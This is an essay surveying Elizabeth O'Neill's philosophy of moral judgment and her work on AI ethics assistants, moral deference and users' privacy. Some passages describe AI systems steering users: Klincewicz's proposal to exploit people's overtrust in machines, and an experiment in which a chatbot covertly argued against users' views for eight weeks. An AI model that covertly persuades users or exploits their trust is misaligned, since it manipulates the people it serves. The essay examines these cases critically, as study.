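# Elizabeth O'Neill on AI, moral reasoning and moral change

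## O'Neill's work on moral judgment and the question of trusting a machine's

Elizabeth O'Neill is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands who writes about how people form moral beliefs and how artificial intelligence (AI) might harm or help their moral thinking. According to her university staff profile, *Elizabeth O'Neill*, she studied history and biology at Brown University, finished a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh in May 2015, and held a research fellowship at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative in 2018–2019. She was still an assistant professor in April 2026, according to the university's job advertisement *Postdoc in Ethics of Technology*.

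Most of this work falls between moral psychology and moral epistemology. Moral psychology is the study of how people arrive at moral judgments, including how much emotion and upbringing contribute. Moral epistemology is the study of what could justify those judgments and whether anyone can know that an action is wrong. A discovery in psychology does not automatically settle a question in epistemology. Someone may learn that one of their beliefs began with revulsion and still wonder whether the belief is true. O'Neill's doctoral dissertation and a paper from the same year are about when such a discovery should make a person less confident in a belief.

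Two more terms matter for the later work on AI. Moral enhancement is the deliberate use of a technology to improve a person's moral judgment, motivation or conduct; philosophers have discussed drugs and genetic interventions as well as computers. Moral deference is accepting a moral judgment because another party makes it, without grasping the reasons for it oneself. For example, you defer if you stop eating meat because a friend who is usually right about such things says it is wrong, and you could not say why, but not if the friend persuades you with an argument about animal pain. Few people object to deferring to doctors and accountants, but deferring about right and wrong makes many philosophers uneasy. O'Neill went on to ask whether that unease remains when the adviser is a very good machine.

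### Which causes of a moral belief matter

A debunking argument challenges a belief by pointing to its origins. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, mentions some easy targets, such as pronouncements people make when very drunk or after seeing an astrologer. In the 2000s Sharon Street and Richard Joyce applied this kind of argument to morality as a whole, with evolution as the suspect origin. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and it is not obvious why moral beliefs that do so should also be true.

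In *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?*, O'Neill (2015) argued that this starts the investigation in the wrong place. The paper separates a belief's proximal cause, the psychological process that directly produces it, from its distal cause, the process that produced the psychological one. For example, disgust is a proximal cause of some moral beliefs, and evolution, which gave people the capacity for disgust, is a distal cause. O'Neill asks whether either kind of cause helps to show that a belief tracks the truth, meaning roughly that the person would probably hold the belief if it were true and probably not if it were false.

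The argument rests on the claim that information about the proximal cause could in principle settle whether the proximal process tracks the truth, unlike information about the distal cause. If the features of that process already show whether it tracks the truth, we learn nothing more about this from its history. But if we know only that evolution was unlikely to produce a truth-tracking process here, we still don't know whether this particular process tracks the truth, because it may be an exception.

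O'Neill does not use notation, but the point can be stated in terms of probability. Let $T$ be the proposition that a belief is true, $R$ a full description of how reliable the process behind it is, and $D$ the facts about where that process came from. The claim is that $P(T \mid R, D) = P(T \mid R)$, meaning that once $R$ is known, learning $D$ does not change the probability that the belief is true.

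O'Neill gives an example from mathematics. Juana learned to reason mathematically from a reputable textbook, while Marta learned from a local mystic who mostly teaches falsehoods and useless tricks. If that is all anyone knows, it makes sense to trust Juana and doubt Marta. But Marta, against the odds, learned a reliable method, and anyone who examined it would see that it no longer matters who taught her.

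Distal causes still matter when the proximal process is too poorly understood to judge, or when the evidence about it conflicts. They can also help with predictions about later generations, whose psychology may continue to evolve. O'Neill's dissertation, *The Epistemological Implications of the Causes of Moral Beliefs* (2015), includes a case where distal causes matter. O'Neill argued that what we know of the psychology behind beliefs about fair distribution is compatible with those beliefs tracking the truth, but that their evolutionary origins leave us without reason to think they do.

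The 2015 paper's most developed example is disgust. Disgust spreads easily, so people refuse juice that has been stirred with a brand-new comb. It is also hard to shift, and people refuse the juice even when it was stirred with a sterilized cockroach. O'Neill calls this combination "stickiness". If a person feels disgust towards an outgroup, the feeling can spread to the group's traditions and symbols, whatever these happen to be, and stay there. Moral facts, if there are any, presumably do not follow this pattern, since a harmless custom does not become wrong because someone finds the people who practise it repulsive. A person should therefore be less confident in moral beliefs that disgust has substantially shaped.

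The argument assumes unusually little. It takes no view on which acts are wrong and needs only the premises that wrongness does not spread from one thing to another as easily as disgust does, and that feeling disgusted by an act is not part of what makes it wrong. But the experiments on how far disgust sways moral judgment are disputed, as O'Neill notes, and if the effect is small, the argument casts doubt on few beliefs. Disgust's stickiness is also a clearer reason to distrust disgust that has spread than to distrust disgust at its original trigger, which might have been something that matters morally.

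O'Neill uses a different method for sympathy, which is to check one component of the process that can be tested independently. Sympathy helps people notice who is in pain, and whether someone is in pain is not itself a moral question. Sympathy leads to errors in both directions. O'Neill cites experiments in which white subjects attributed less pain to Black people, and others in which subjects responded with empathy to videos of people mistreating a robot. In one study, participants destroyed a robot when told to, and one of them said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy." O'Neill admits that the step from feeling for the robot to *believing* that it suffers is a critical link, and the evidence for that step is thinner (it includes reports of soldiers who risked their lives to rescue robots). O'Neill therefore advises only that we trust sympathy-based beliefs about pain less until we know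 where sympathy goes wrong, not that we ignore sympathy.

### Norms, and whose moral concepts a machine would learn

In this literature, a norm is a rule, written or unwritten, that a group's members follow and expect one another to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close people may stand in conversation. These examples raise the question of which norms are *moral* norms.

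Psychologists have often distinguished moral norms from conventional ones. Pulling another child's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it, while talking out of turn is wrong only because the school has a rule. Moral foundations theory instead divides morality itself into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity. In *Kinds of norms* (2017), O'Neill reviewed these schemes and recommended pluralism. She argued that classifying norms in more than one way is useful because they differ along several dimensions, and which of these matters depends on what one is trying to find out.

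The following year O'Neill took up the cross-cultural side with Edouard Machery, the Pittsburgh philosopher who had chaired O'Neill's dissertation committee. In *The normative sense*, O'Neill and Machery (2018) concluded that the moral–conventional distinction is probably not universal, and that several other concepts and principles proposed as universals may not be either. They still considered two universals possible. People everywhere may externalize norms, experiencing them as outside demands that bind regardless of what anyone wants, and every culture may have norms about some of the same areas of life.

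The distinction still has defenders. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, published in *Mind*, finds serious difficulties in the standard accounts and proposes a new one, in which moral and conventional judgments differ in how far social practices ground them. That account could be right even if many cultures never sort norms this way, so it is mostly compatible with the 2018 conclusion. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* goes further than O'Neill in the other direction, proposing that social norms depend on a mixture of psychological mechanisms that varies across norms and people.

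This is a problem for any plan to give a machine "the" moral concepts. If even the boundary between a moral rule and a mere custom varies from place to place, a machine that has learned to draw it has learned some particular people's way of drawing it. A system could learn several ways, but it would then need a basis for choosing among them when a user asks for advice. O'Neill raises a closely related problem in Eindhoven University of Technology's interview *Evaluating whether AI systems are ethical*, but doesn't mention the papers on norms there, so the connection is an inference. The example in the interview is fairness, which people and cultures interpret differently and computer scientists have turned into dozens of formal definitions. A builder has to decide which interpretation suits the case at hand. If the machine is meant to *reason* with ethical concepts, someone must also decide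 which concepts it should have at all. O'Neill is optimistic that philosophy can help with these decisions if it is combined with a deep empirical understanding of what people value.

### The artificial ethicist

The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research awarded O'Neill a Veni grant of 250,000 euros, for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, in its 2018 round. The organisation funded 154 of 1,115 proposals in that round, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Record of eight Veni grants for TU/e*. O'Neill's funded project ran from February 2019 to the end of 2022.

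Eindhoven University of Technology's *The Artificial Ethicists [Veni]* describes a hypothetical AI that has learned concepts of morality and obligation from enormous datasets of human actions, reactions, judgments and theories. It can advise you on whether to become a pacifist or when to react to an injustice, based on either your own values or the values it thinks you ought to have. O'Neill calls such a system an artificial ethicist. It would probably disagree with you sometimes, even about your most fundamental values. It might be able to explain some of these disagreements, but its abilities would so far exceed yours that no human could follow all its arguments. Under what conditions, if any, should you defer to it?

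O'Neill planned to work out what features an artificial ethicist would be likely to have and how it would differ from a human who offers moral testimony. She would then examine how anyone could evaluate the reliability of its judgments. Finally, she planned to ask whether there are epistemic or moral reasons not to defer to the machine even if one has good reason to think it more reliable than oneself.

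Establishing that a machine is a reliable moral adviser is harder than it may look. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but the obvious check on a moral adviser is our own moral judgment, which the adviser is meant to correct. If the machine agrees with us on every test case, we learn little about the cases where it would differ, and if it disagrees, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone who is mistaken.

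The 2015 paper suggests a way around this, although the project description does not make the connection and the application to machines here is not O'Neill's. Neither of the paper's methods requires knowing which moral judgments are true. One can check whether the machine's verdicts depend on factors that no plausible moral fact would depend on. One of O'Neill's examples is the order in which someone considers moral questions, so if a machine's verdicts change with that order, there is reason to doubt them whatever the right verdicts are. One can also test a component of the machine's judgment, such as how accurately it judges who is in pain or what an action will cause. Passing such tests would not show that its moral judgments are true. O'Neill was similarly sceptical in 2015 about confirming that human moral judgment is reliable, and thought it easier to establish that it is unreliable.

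In this comparison, a system's training corresponds to evolution. When nobody understands the system's inner workings well enough to judge them, its training is legitimate evidence. But Marta's case shows the risk of relying too heavily on that evidence, because a bad education can leave someone with a good method, and presumably the reverse.

Suppose all that went well and, to invent some figures, a person gets hard moral questions right six times in ten and the artificial ethicist nine times in ten. Following the machine then means doing the right thing more often, and anyone who still refuses has to name something that matters besides getting the answer right. The usual candidate is understanding one's own reasons. But the people and animals who suffer from a wrong decision gain nothing if whoever made it did their own thinking. The question is still debated, and *Against Moral Deference*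 (2026) discusses a version from Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku in which engineers have fixed both the technical problems and the bias.

In the Eindhoven interview, O'Neill uses artificial general intelligence, which did not exist at the time, as a thought experiment. There the term means an AI that works on its own in many different settings and can alter itself to serve its goals. Thinking about how such a system could learn moral concepts, and how we could assess its judgments without fully understanding it, is meant to help us understand human moral psychology and to yield general strategies for evaluating moral judgments and deciding when to defer to them. O'Neill wants to apply these strategies to the much simpler systems that already influence who gets a job, parole or government benefits. In O'Neill's view, institutions adopted many of these systems without adequate evaluation.

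The thought experiment should carry over only partly to a parole office. Both cases raise the problem of how to assess an opaque system whose verdicts we sometimes dispute. The case for deference carries over less well, because a parole algorithm has no moral concepts and offers no moral insight beyond the official's own. The official who relies on it is also deciding somebody else's future, whereas the imagined user of an artificial ethicist is asking how to live. Reasons for trusting the artificial ethicist could therefore fail to justify trusting the algorithm. The conversational part of the scenario soon stopped being futuristic, as ChatGPT came out a month before the project ended. In 2023 O'Neill won a small grant to study the roles of computers in moral conversation (Eindhoven University of Technology, *XS grant for Elizabeth O'Neill*).

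The Veni grant supported a handbook chapter by O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (2022). The chapter is about helping people live up to values they already hold. It expressly leaves aside improving someone's moral judgments outright, which may require changing those values, so it mostly does not cover the artificial ethicist that tells you your deepest values are mistaken. O'Neill's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, runs to 2025 and includes no separate paper on the artificial ethicist.

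## How an AI ethics assistant would help a person reason

The 2022 chapter uses an everyday example throughout. Flora is in a restaurant with friends, who have been arguing about climate change, animal welfare and diet. When the waiter arrives, she can't decide between locally sourced roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon and vegan quinoa. She cares about animals and the environment, but she doesn't know whether fish feel pain, how the chickens lived or which dish took the most resources to produce. O'Neill and colleagues ask how an AI system could help her, and whether she would have reason to use one.

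They call this an artificial ethics assistant, meaning an AI system that people design and use to improve human moral reasoning and decision-making. They prefer this name to the older "artificial moral advisor" because that name leaves it unclear whether the machine itself is moral, and because advice is only one kind of help. They count a value as moral if Flora considers it moral, and don't try to say what makes a value moral.

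### What would count as an improvement

Flora could get lunch wrong by her own standards in several ways. She might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian but fail to act on that judgment, ordering the roast beef because it is delicious. She might misapply her values, either because she wrongly believes that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon or because she has more sympathy for cows than for chickens, which she regards as a bias. Her values themselves might also be mistaken. After listening to her friends, Flora begins to doubt her assumption that ecosystems matter only as a means to other things, and she might come to think that she has always given human welfare too much weight relative to animal welfare.

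O'Neill and colleagues concentrate on the misapplied values. An assistant that helps Flora's judgments and decisions fit her core values, whether or not those values are right, performs what they call the individual value alignment function. They leave aside outright improvement, which they call the moral improvement function. The narrower aim is attractive because people who disagree about whether morality is mainly about compassion or loyalty can all agree that they sometimes misjudge a case. Its obvious drawback is that an assistant could perform this function perfectly for someone with terrible values.

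Applying a value can be hard to distinguish from revising it. Suppose the assistant tells Flora that fish probably feel pain. Her existing beliefs may not settle whether the "animals" she cares about ever included salmon, so she may have to decide. It would then be hard to say whether she had applied her old value or adopted a slightly different one.

### How the system would learn what Flora values

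To give personal advice, the assistant needs moral data, meaning information about Flora's values, moral beliefs and patterns of moral judgment. O'Neill and colleagues list several ways to get it. The assistant could give Flora a long survey about what she considers relevant, or about her verdicts on imagined cases, and then ask specific questions to fill the gaps. It could also infer her values from what she buys. With data on other people, it could use correlations. For example, if most people who cycle to work and buy free-range eggs also avoid beef, Flora might want to avoid it too. The assistant could also learn from her corrections to its recommendations.

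Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, had a definite idea of what to do with such information. Their user gives each value on a list, such as environmental protection or not harming others, a weight between 0 and 1. The system rates how far each possible action upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 to −1, and takes the weights into account. The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum,

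$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of value $i$ and $u_i(a)$ is the rating of action $a$ on that value.

In an invented example, Flora might give the environment a weight of 0.9 and not harming animals a weight of 0.6. The beef rates −0.9 for the environment and −0.3 for animals, while the factory-farmed chicken rates −0.3 and −0.9. The weighted totals are −0.99 for the beef and −0.81 for the chicken, so the chicken ranks higher. If Flora swaps the two weights, the beef ranks higher. The quinoa presumably scores better than both. The advice can therefore depend on numbers that she may have picked in a few seconds.

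Savulescu and Maslen's system would also adjust the weights to match what the user does. If Flora gives in to temptation and orders the beef, the system might wrongly treat this lapse as evidence that she cares less about animals than she claimed, and recommend beef more readily next time. Surveys have the opposite fault, because people may describe the values they would like to have rather than the ones they hold.

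### Help before the meal and help at the table

O'Neill and colleagues distinguish two kinds of help by when Flora gets it. Preparatory assistance is advice or training she gets before she considers a particular moral question, and on-the-spot assistance is advice or support she gets while considering it. The distinction is rough, as they acknowledge, because working through a decision about lunch today also prepares her for tomorrow's decision.

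As an adviser, the assistant can offer Flora information and recommendations at either stage. As a trainer, it improves one of her abilities before she deliberates. As a facilitator, it helps her use an ability while she deliberates, for example by drawing her attention to something she tends to overlook.

Training would mostly target how Flora thinks rather than what she concludes. O'Neill and colleagues cite a proposal by Schaefer and Savulescu to improve people's logic, grasp of concepts, factual knowledge, openness and empathy, and to deal with their biases, on the theory that this would help people whatever their values. For example, Flora could practise recognizing how others feel, or spotting the moral questions in an ordinary shopping trip. Empathy seems the least neutral of these aims. Some people think morality requires less empathy, and O'Neill's 2015 paper describes several ways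 sympathy leads people astray.

The assistant could also help Flora find out what she already thinks. O'Neill and colleagues call this its "moral psychologist" function. The system looks for patterns in her judgments to identify the principles behind them, and for conflicts among her beliefs or between her beliefs and her actions. Suppose Flora says it is wrong to keep a dog in a tiny cage and wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, but regularly orders factory-farmed chicken. The assistant could point out the principle she seems to hold and the habit that seems to conflict with it, and she could decide which to keep.

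Such an assistant could use a method from the philosopher Martin Peterson, which arranges cases in a "moral space" by how similar they are. Each clear case comes with a principle, and a new case falls under the principle of the clear case it most resembles. An assistant that had learned Flora's judgments of similarity could predict her verdict on the chicken and alert her if she gave a different one. The alert would show only a possible inconsistency, because Flora may have noticed a difference between the cases that the model leaves out.

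Once the waiter is standing there, Flora needs something quicker. If she has already decided to eat less meat, the assistant can screen the menu for her. Savulescu and Maslen had this sort of help in mind for their moral organizer, which finds ways for users to meet their moral goals and alerts them when they haven't yet done so. Their moral environment monitor tracks conditions that affect a person's reasoning, such as stress and lack of sleep, so it might suggest that Flora put off a big decision until she has slept. It can also help her prepare, if she learns from it when she reasons badly and plans accordingly. Their prompter asks the user a series of questions, including whether she expects to feel ashamed afterwards.

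A reminder may be more useful than any of these. In another scene in the chapter, Flora's grandmother has lovingly grilled a chicken for her. Flora has regretted forgetting about the cook's feelings on similar occasions, so the assistant reminds her to think about them but doesn't tell her whether to eat the chicken.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, put much more weight on the recommendation. They started from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Their adviser approximates this judge but begins with the user's principles, so its verdicts are conditional on them. For example, it could tell users which restaurant they ought to go to if they hold certain principles. It could also rank the other options by how well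 they fit and take account of a vegetarian partner. They point to evidence that a restaurant's name or the colour of its sign can sway people who think they are choosing on health or ethics, and a machine with good data should be able to help reduce such influences.

But Flora could follow such a ranking for years without learning to make one. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's "Socratic Assistant", as O'Neill and colleagues describe it, would instead discuss her beliefs with her and test whether they stand up to facts, logic and ethical scrutiny. It might ask why she thinks local food is better for the environment. This would be slow for a decision like what to order for lunch. But the ultimate aim is for her to reason well without the assistant, so its help with one decision is also meant to prepare her for later ones.

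### Klincewicz's case for a machine that argues

Michał Klincewicz had objected to relying on the user's own values six years before the chapter came out. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016), he imagines John, a white American who grew up among racists and became one. Because of his racism, John doesn't report a police officer he sees verbally abusing a Chinese person. John gets Savulescu and Maslen's system and gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight, and the system advises him to report the officer. Klincewicz expects John to ignore this advice, because John believes that he cares a great deal about justice and that Chinese people don't count.

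I think this is a good objection to the weighted list, and it applies not only to racists. The weights show how much a value matters to someone but not whom they apply it to. Flora's uncertainty about salmon is a mild example of the same omission.

Klincewicz's solution is a system that can answer John's moral questions with a yes or no and then give reasons. It would argue that he should report the abuse, starting from uncontroversial premises and using a theory such as Kant's or utilitarianism, perhaps whichever is closest to John's outlook. Klincewicz admits that John would probably still side with his racism. But he would at least have to face the conflict, and there is some chance that he would trust the machine over his own beliefs. People sometimes trust automated systems more than they should, and Klincewicz proposes to take advantage of this.

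Klincewicz answers the charge of paternalism by saying that the system persuades John without coercing him and leaves the decision to him. It also invites him to deliberate, whereas manipulation gives someone reasons in a way that disrupts deliberation. This defence doesn't fit well with the appeal to excessive trust, since John hasn't been persuaded by the arguments if he gives in because he overrates computers. Klincewicz also treats John's decision to use the system as a form of consent, but a man who is content with his views has little reason to use it.

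The 2022 chapter keeps Klincewicz's idea as one option among many. The assistant could offer Flora arguments for and against changing her core values, based on premises she accepts or probably would accept. It could tell her what people who share her other moral views think about eating meat, or guide her through the methods of a religious or philosophical tradition she follows. This seems more promising for Flora than for John, since she already has doubts and wants help with them.

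### From recommender systems to language models

In October 2022, O'Neill and colleagues thought that the most feasible assistant in the near term was a recommender system, like Spotify's, that would also take the user's moral values into account. A listener could use it to avoid songs with misogynistic lyrics. Apps for finding humane restaurants already existed, but no system let people personalize its recommendations by their moral values in any detail.

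ChatGPT came out the next month. A recommender system might have put the quinoa at the top of Flora's list, but a language model can also interview her about her values, explain the case against factory farming and then argue the other side, all in one conversation. Most of the roles described in the chapter no longer need separate software. Getting consistent advice from a language model is harder. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) compares models like ChatGPT to "freelance writers without enduring evaluative commitments", whose advice depends heavily on how the user words the question.

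Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose to fix this with a personalized model called iSAGE. Developers would further train a language model on material the user selects, such as diaries, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas, possibly with data on behaviour as well. When asked for advice, iSAGE would describe the kind of person who would make the user's past choices, infer that person's priorities and predict what they would do now. It would also give its reasons and degree of confidence. In their example, Alex values her family but has a new job with long hours. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often, suggests video calls, and points out that career seems to have overtaken family among her priorities, so that Alex can consider whether she wants that.

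Giubilini and colleagues argue that earlier proposals treated a person's values as static. They extend this criticism to Klincewicz's later idea of an AI that nudges people through Stoic exercises, such as imagining a calamity, because Stoicism may not suit a user whose values change. The criticism is a little unfair to Savulescu and Maslen, whose weights were supposed to change with the user's behaviour. The proposed iSAGE would add a record of how the user's values change, which the user could inspect and dispute. Giubilini and colleagues cite studies in which language models inferred people's preferences fairly well, but acknowledge that nobody had yet tested these abilities for moral guidance.

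A better record doesn't by itself explain why Flora ordered the beef. Lang proposes that the assistant keep two models of the user, one as she is and one as she wants to be, and give whatever advice should narrow the gap. A lapse then changes only the first model. But suppose Flora, reminded of her vegetarian ideals, replies that she doesn't hold them. The assistant may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses for the beef. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between her old and latest values the Anchoring Problem. The assistant would miss real changes if it always kept to the old values and endorse every excuse if it always accepted the new ones.

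Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the assistant and the user must each explain themselves. The assistant would ask Flora what changed and how she felt when it reminded her, and it would expect a fuller explanation for a large, sudden change than for a small one. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests she is making an excuse, whereas feeling estranged from the old ideal suggests a real change. I'm less confident about this test than Lang is, because people who sincerely abandon a strict upbringing often feel guilty for years. Lang accepts that such signs can mislead, citing Huck Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong.

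Matthieu Queloz objects to personalization in general because a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that this objection works only against assistants that dictate an answer, and that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. The objection does seem to apply to iSAGE's style of advice, which is a prediction. Flora may want to know what someone with her history would order, but she could reasonably answer that she is trying to change.

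*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) makes the related argument that an assistant has to show its user sound moral reasoning, because correct verdicts alone won't improve anyone. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) built a system along these lines that follows a 20-step procedure. It begins with an intuitive judgment, looks for principles that conflict with it and ends with a revised judgment and a justification. Several language models separately suggest principles, raise counterarguments and score the considerations on each side. Kim and Ahn ran four versions 500 times each and found that spreading the reasoning across several models was associated with advice that was better justified and fitted ethical norms more closely.

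However, the system's own language models did the scoring, with no human ethicists involved, and Kim and Ahn leave the system's effect on users to later studies. They measured only the advice's consistency, justification, procedure and fit with norms. Testing whether an assistant does what O'Neill and colleagues had in mind would require following people like Flora for a while to see whether what they order comes closer to what they care about.

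## Three problems with AI ethics assistants, and the replies

Even if that test showed that Flora's lunches came closer to what she cares about, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer would still object to the assistant. It would need a dangerous amount of information about her, other people's values would shape its advice in ways she couldn't trace, and she might end up doing the right thing without knowing why it was right.

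### What the assistant knows about Flora

The moral data needed for personal advice may include patterns in Flora's judgments that she hasn't noticed. O'Neill and colleagues imagine other people wanting to see such data, such as a landlord checking whether an applicant has little regard for property rights, or someone wondering whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is not so bad. Employers, divorce lawyers and the police would be interested too, and anyone who stole the data could use it to blackmail people or expose dissidents. This information is unusually sensitive because people tolerate moral disagreement less well than other disagreement. Until now, outsiders have had to piece together a person's values from rumour, behaviour and whatever the person chose to tell them. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that there is reason to be wary of highly personalized assistants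 until much better protections exist.

One technical protection is federated learning, in which each user's device computes an update to a shared model and sends only that update, so the raw data stays on the device. O'Neill and colleagues mention it in a note and leave open how much it would help. It should make mass theft of records harder, but it wouldn't stop a landlord from asking Flora to open the app and show him her profile. She might agree if she needs the flat, so a rule requiring her consent wouldn't protect her much, and the law would have to forbid him to ask. Such a law would have precedents, since many countries already protect closely related data such as religious affiliation and voting records.

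People who never use an assistant are harder to protect. Data from users might show that people with a certain shopping pattern often hold a certain moral view, and anyone who can see a non-user's purchases could then guess at that person's views. Suppose 30% of people with some shopping pattern think it's fine to skip the last month's rent, compared with 10% of everyone else. A landlord who turned away everyone with that pattern would be wrong about seven in ten of them. Keeping Flora's record on her phone doesn't prevent this, because the landlord needs only the general link between purchases and views. Limits on how people may use such predictions would help more than better security.

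How much of this applies depends on the assistant's design. iSAGE would keep a history of its user's changing values, which a divorce lawyer would want to read. An assistant that asked Flora about her values at the start of each conversation and then deleted the answers would put her at much less risk, though its advice would fit her less well. Refusing to build dedicated assistants wouldn't stop companies from collecting moral data. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, points out that people often turn to general-purpose chatbots for moral orientation, mostly without telling anyone.

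### Whose values shape the advice

Other people built Flora's assistant, and their values partly determine its advice. They decided which options it would present and in what format, and no format is neutral, since even the order of the options can affect her reasoning. The system is too complicated, and the decisions behind it too numerous, for her to trace their effects. O'Neill and colleagues infer that she could probably never adequately confirm that the assistant performs the individual value alignment function. They grant that she takes an active part, can reject any recommendation and can stop whenever she likes. But she may never see the options that the assistant leaves out.

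MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, is a clear example. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a professional ethicist trained the program by rating possible responses to each case on four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and choosing the right response. The program then derived a procedure that fitted all the trainer's answers. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so a doctor who consulted it got an approximation of one ethicist's opinion. This kind of influence is harder to see in a language model. Richter cites research in which recent versions of ChatGPT gave mostly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. A model with that leaning might advise Flora to switch from chicken to beef, because one cow provides far more meals than one chicken, and she could easily mistake the advice for plain arithmetic.

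Whether such influence is bad depends on what the assistant is for. If it is meant to fit Flora's own values, any push away from them is a failure, but if it serves the moral improvement function, a push may be what the user needs. John, the racist in Klincewicz's example, would get better advice from a designer who overrode his values than from one who followed them. O'Neill and colleagues worry mainly about users whose values are mostly sound and whom the assistant might make worse. But John also thinks his values are sound, so users can't easily tell which case they are in.

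An obvious reply is that all advice is subject to outside influence. Flora can't trace everything that shaped her grandmother's views, and publishers decided which books about vegetarianism Flora could buy. If untraceable influence were a good enough reason to refuse advice, she would have to refuse nearly all of it. But everyone who reads a book sees the same text, so a critic can find a slant and warn other readers. That is harder with an assistant, which may tell each user something different in private.

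An AI assistant seems to differ from a human adviser mostly in degree, but some of the differences are large. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

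People may also resist a machine's views less than a person's. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants argued less with the supposed chatbot and were more open to its position, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

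In these experiments the persuader argued openly, but O'Neill and colleagues also worry about hidden influence from companies or partisans with an agenda. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

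This is fairly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about ethics assistants. An economic policy may seldom come up in everyday chats, whereas people would consult an ethics assistant about morality on purpose. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Flora, though, would seek such conversations out. The closest match to her situation would be a group that asked a chatbot with a hidden aim for advice on the topic, and the experiment had no such group.

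The size of the open conversation's effect isn't alarming in itself, because a large change of mind may be the result of good arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

Companies could also tell users what a chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants saw a card showing the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before the chat. By the study's estimates, the card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a label had only a small effect. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Perhaps seeing the instructions puts people on guard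 more than a general warning does, or perhaps evidence about a factual claim is just as convincing when it comes from an open advocate. Companies can disclose only the aims they know about, though, and much of the influence that worries O'Neill and colleagues comes from design choices made without an agenda.

Flora could check the assistant by asking the same question with the options in a different order, or by consulting another company's assistant. These checks would catch some distortions but probably not a gradual change in her values. If the assistant has shifted her values over a year, its advice will seem to fit them well. She could write down her judgments before she starts and compare them later, but she would then have to decide whether a change was growth or damage. The argument therefore shows that she can't be sure of the assistant, but it doesn't rule out reasonable grounds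 for trusting it, which are usually the most she has with people.

### Eating the chicken without knowing why

In the earlier scene with Flora's grandmother, the assistant only reminded Flora to think about the cook's feelings. O'Neill and colleagues also consider an assistant that recommends an action. Suppose that, given Flora's values and the circumstances, the best thing to do is eat the chicken. The assistant tells her to eat it, and she does so only because it told her to. She doesn't recognize that she should appreciate her grandmother's efforts, or that accepting the dish would show respect. According to O'Neill and colleagues, her action might not be a moral action, and she'll be no better at handling a similar dinner in the future.

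They take the argument's premise about why reasons matter from the philosopher Philip Nickel, who proposed a "recognition requirement" in 2001. Nickel holds that "morality requires one to act from an understanding of moral claims", and that fully understanding them includes grasping what justifies them. The other premises are that Flora can't find the justification herself and that the assistant can't give it to her, because the computation behind its advice is too complex for anyone to understand. If all this is right, her only option is moral deference.

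Nickel's requirement is more plausible for this meal than for many others. Flora's accepting the chicken is good largely because it expresses appreciation, so not understanding why she should accept it might spoil the gesture. Her grandmother could reasonably be hurt to learn that she was following an app. But if Flora picks the quinoa over the beef because the app says so, her not understanding why might matter little, since the effect on the climate is the same either way.

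O'Neill and colleagues accept that deferring to another person may sometimes be fine, for example when the stakes are low or when others are likely to do better on a hard question. They suggest that deferring to an AI could be different because people can hold a human adviser responsible. This may be a good reason to prefer human advisers, but it doesn't solve the problem about understanding, because Flora could hold a friend responsible for bad advice and still not know why she should eat the chicken.

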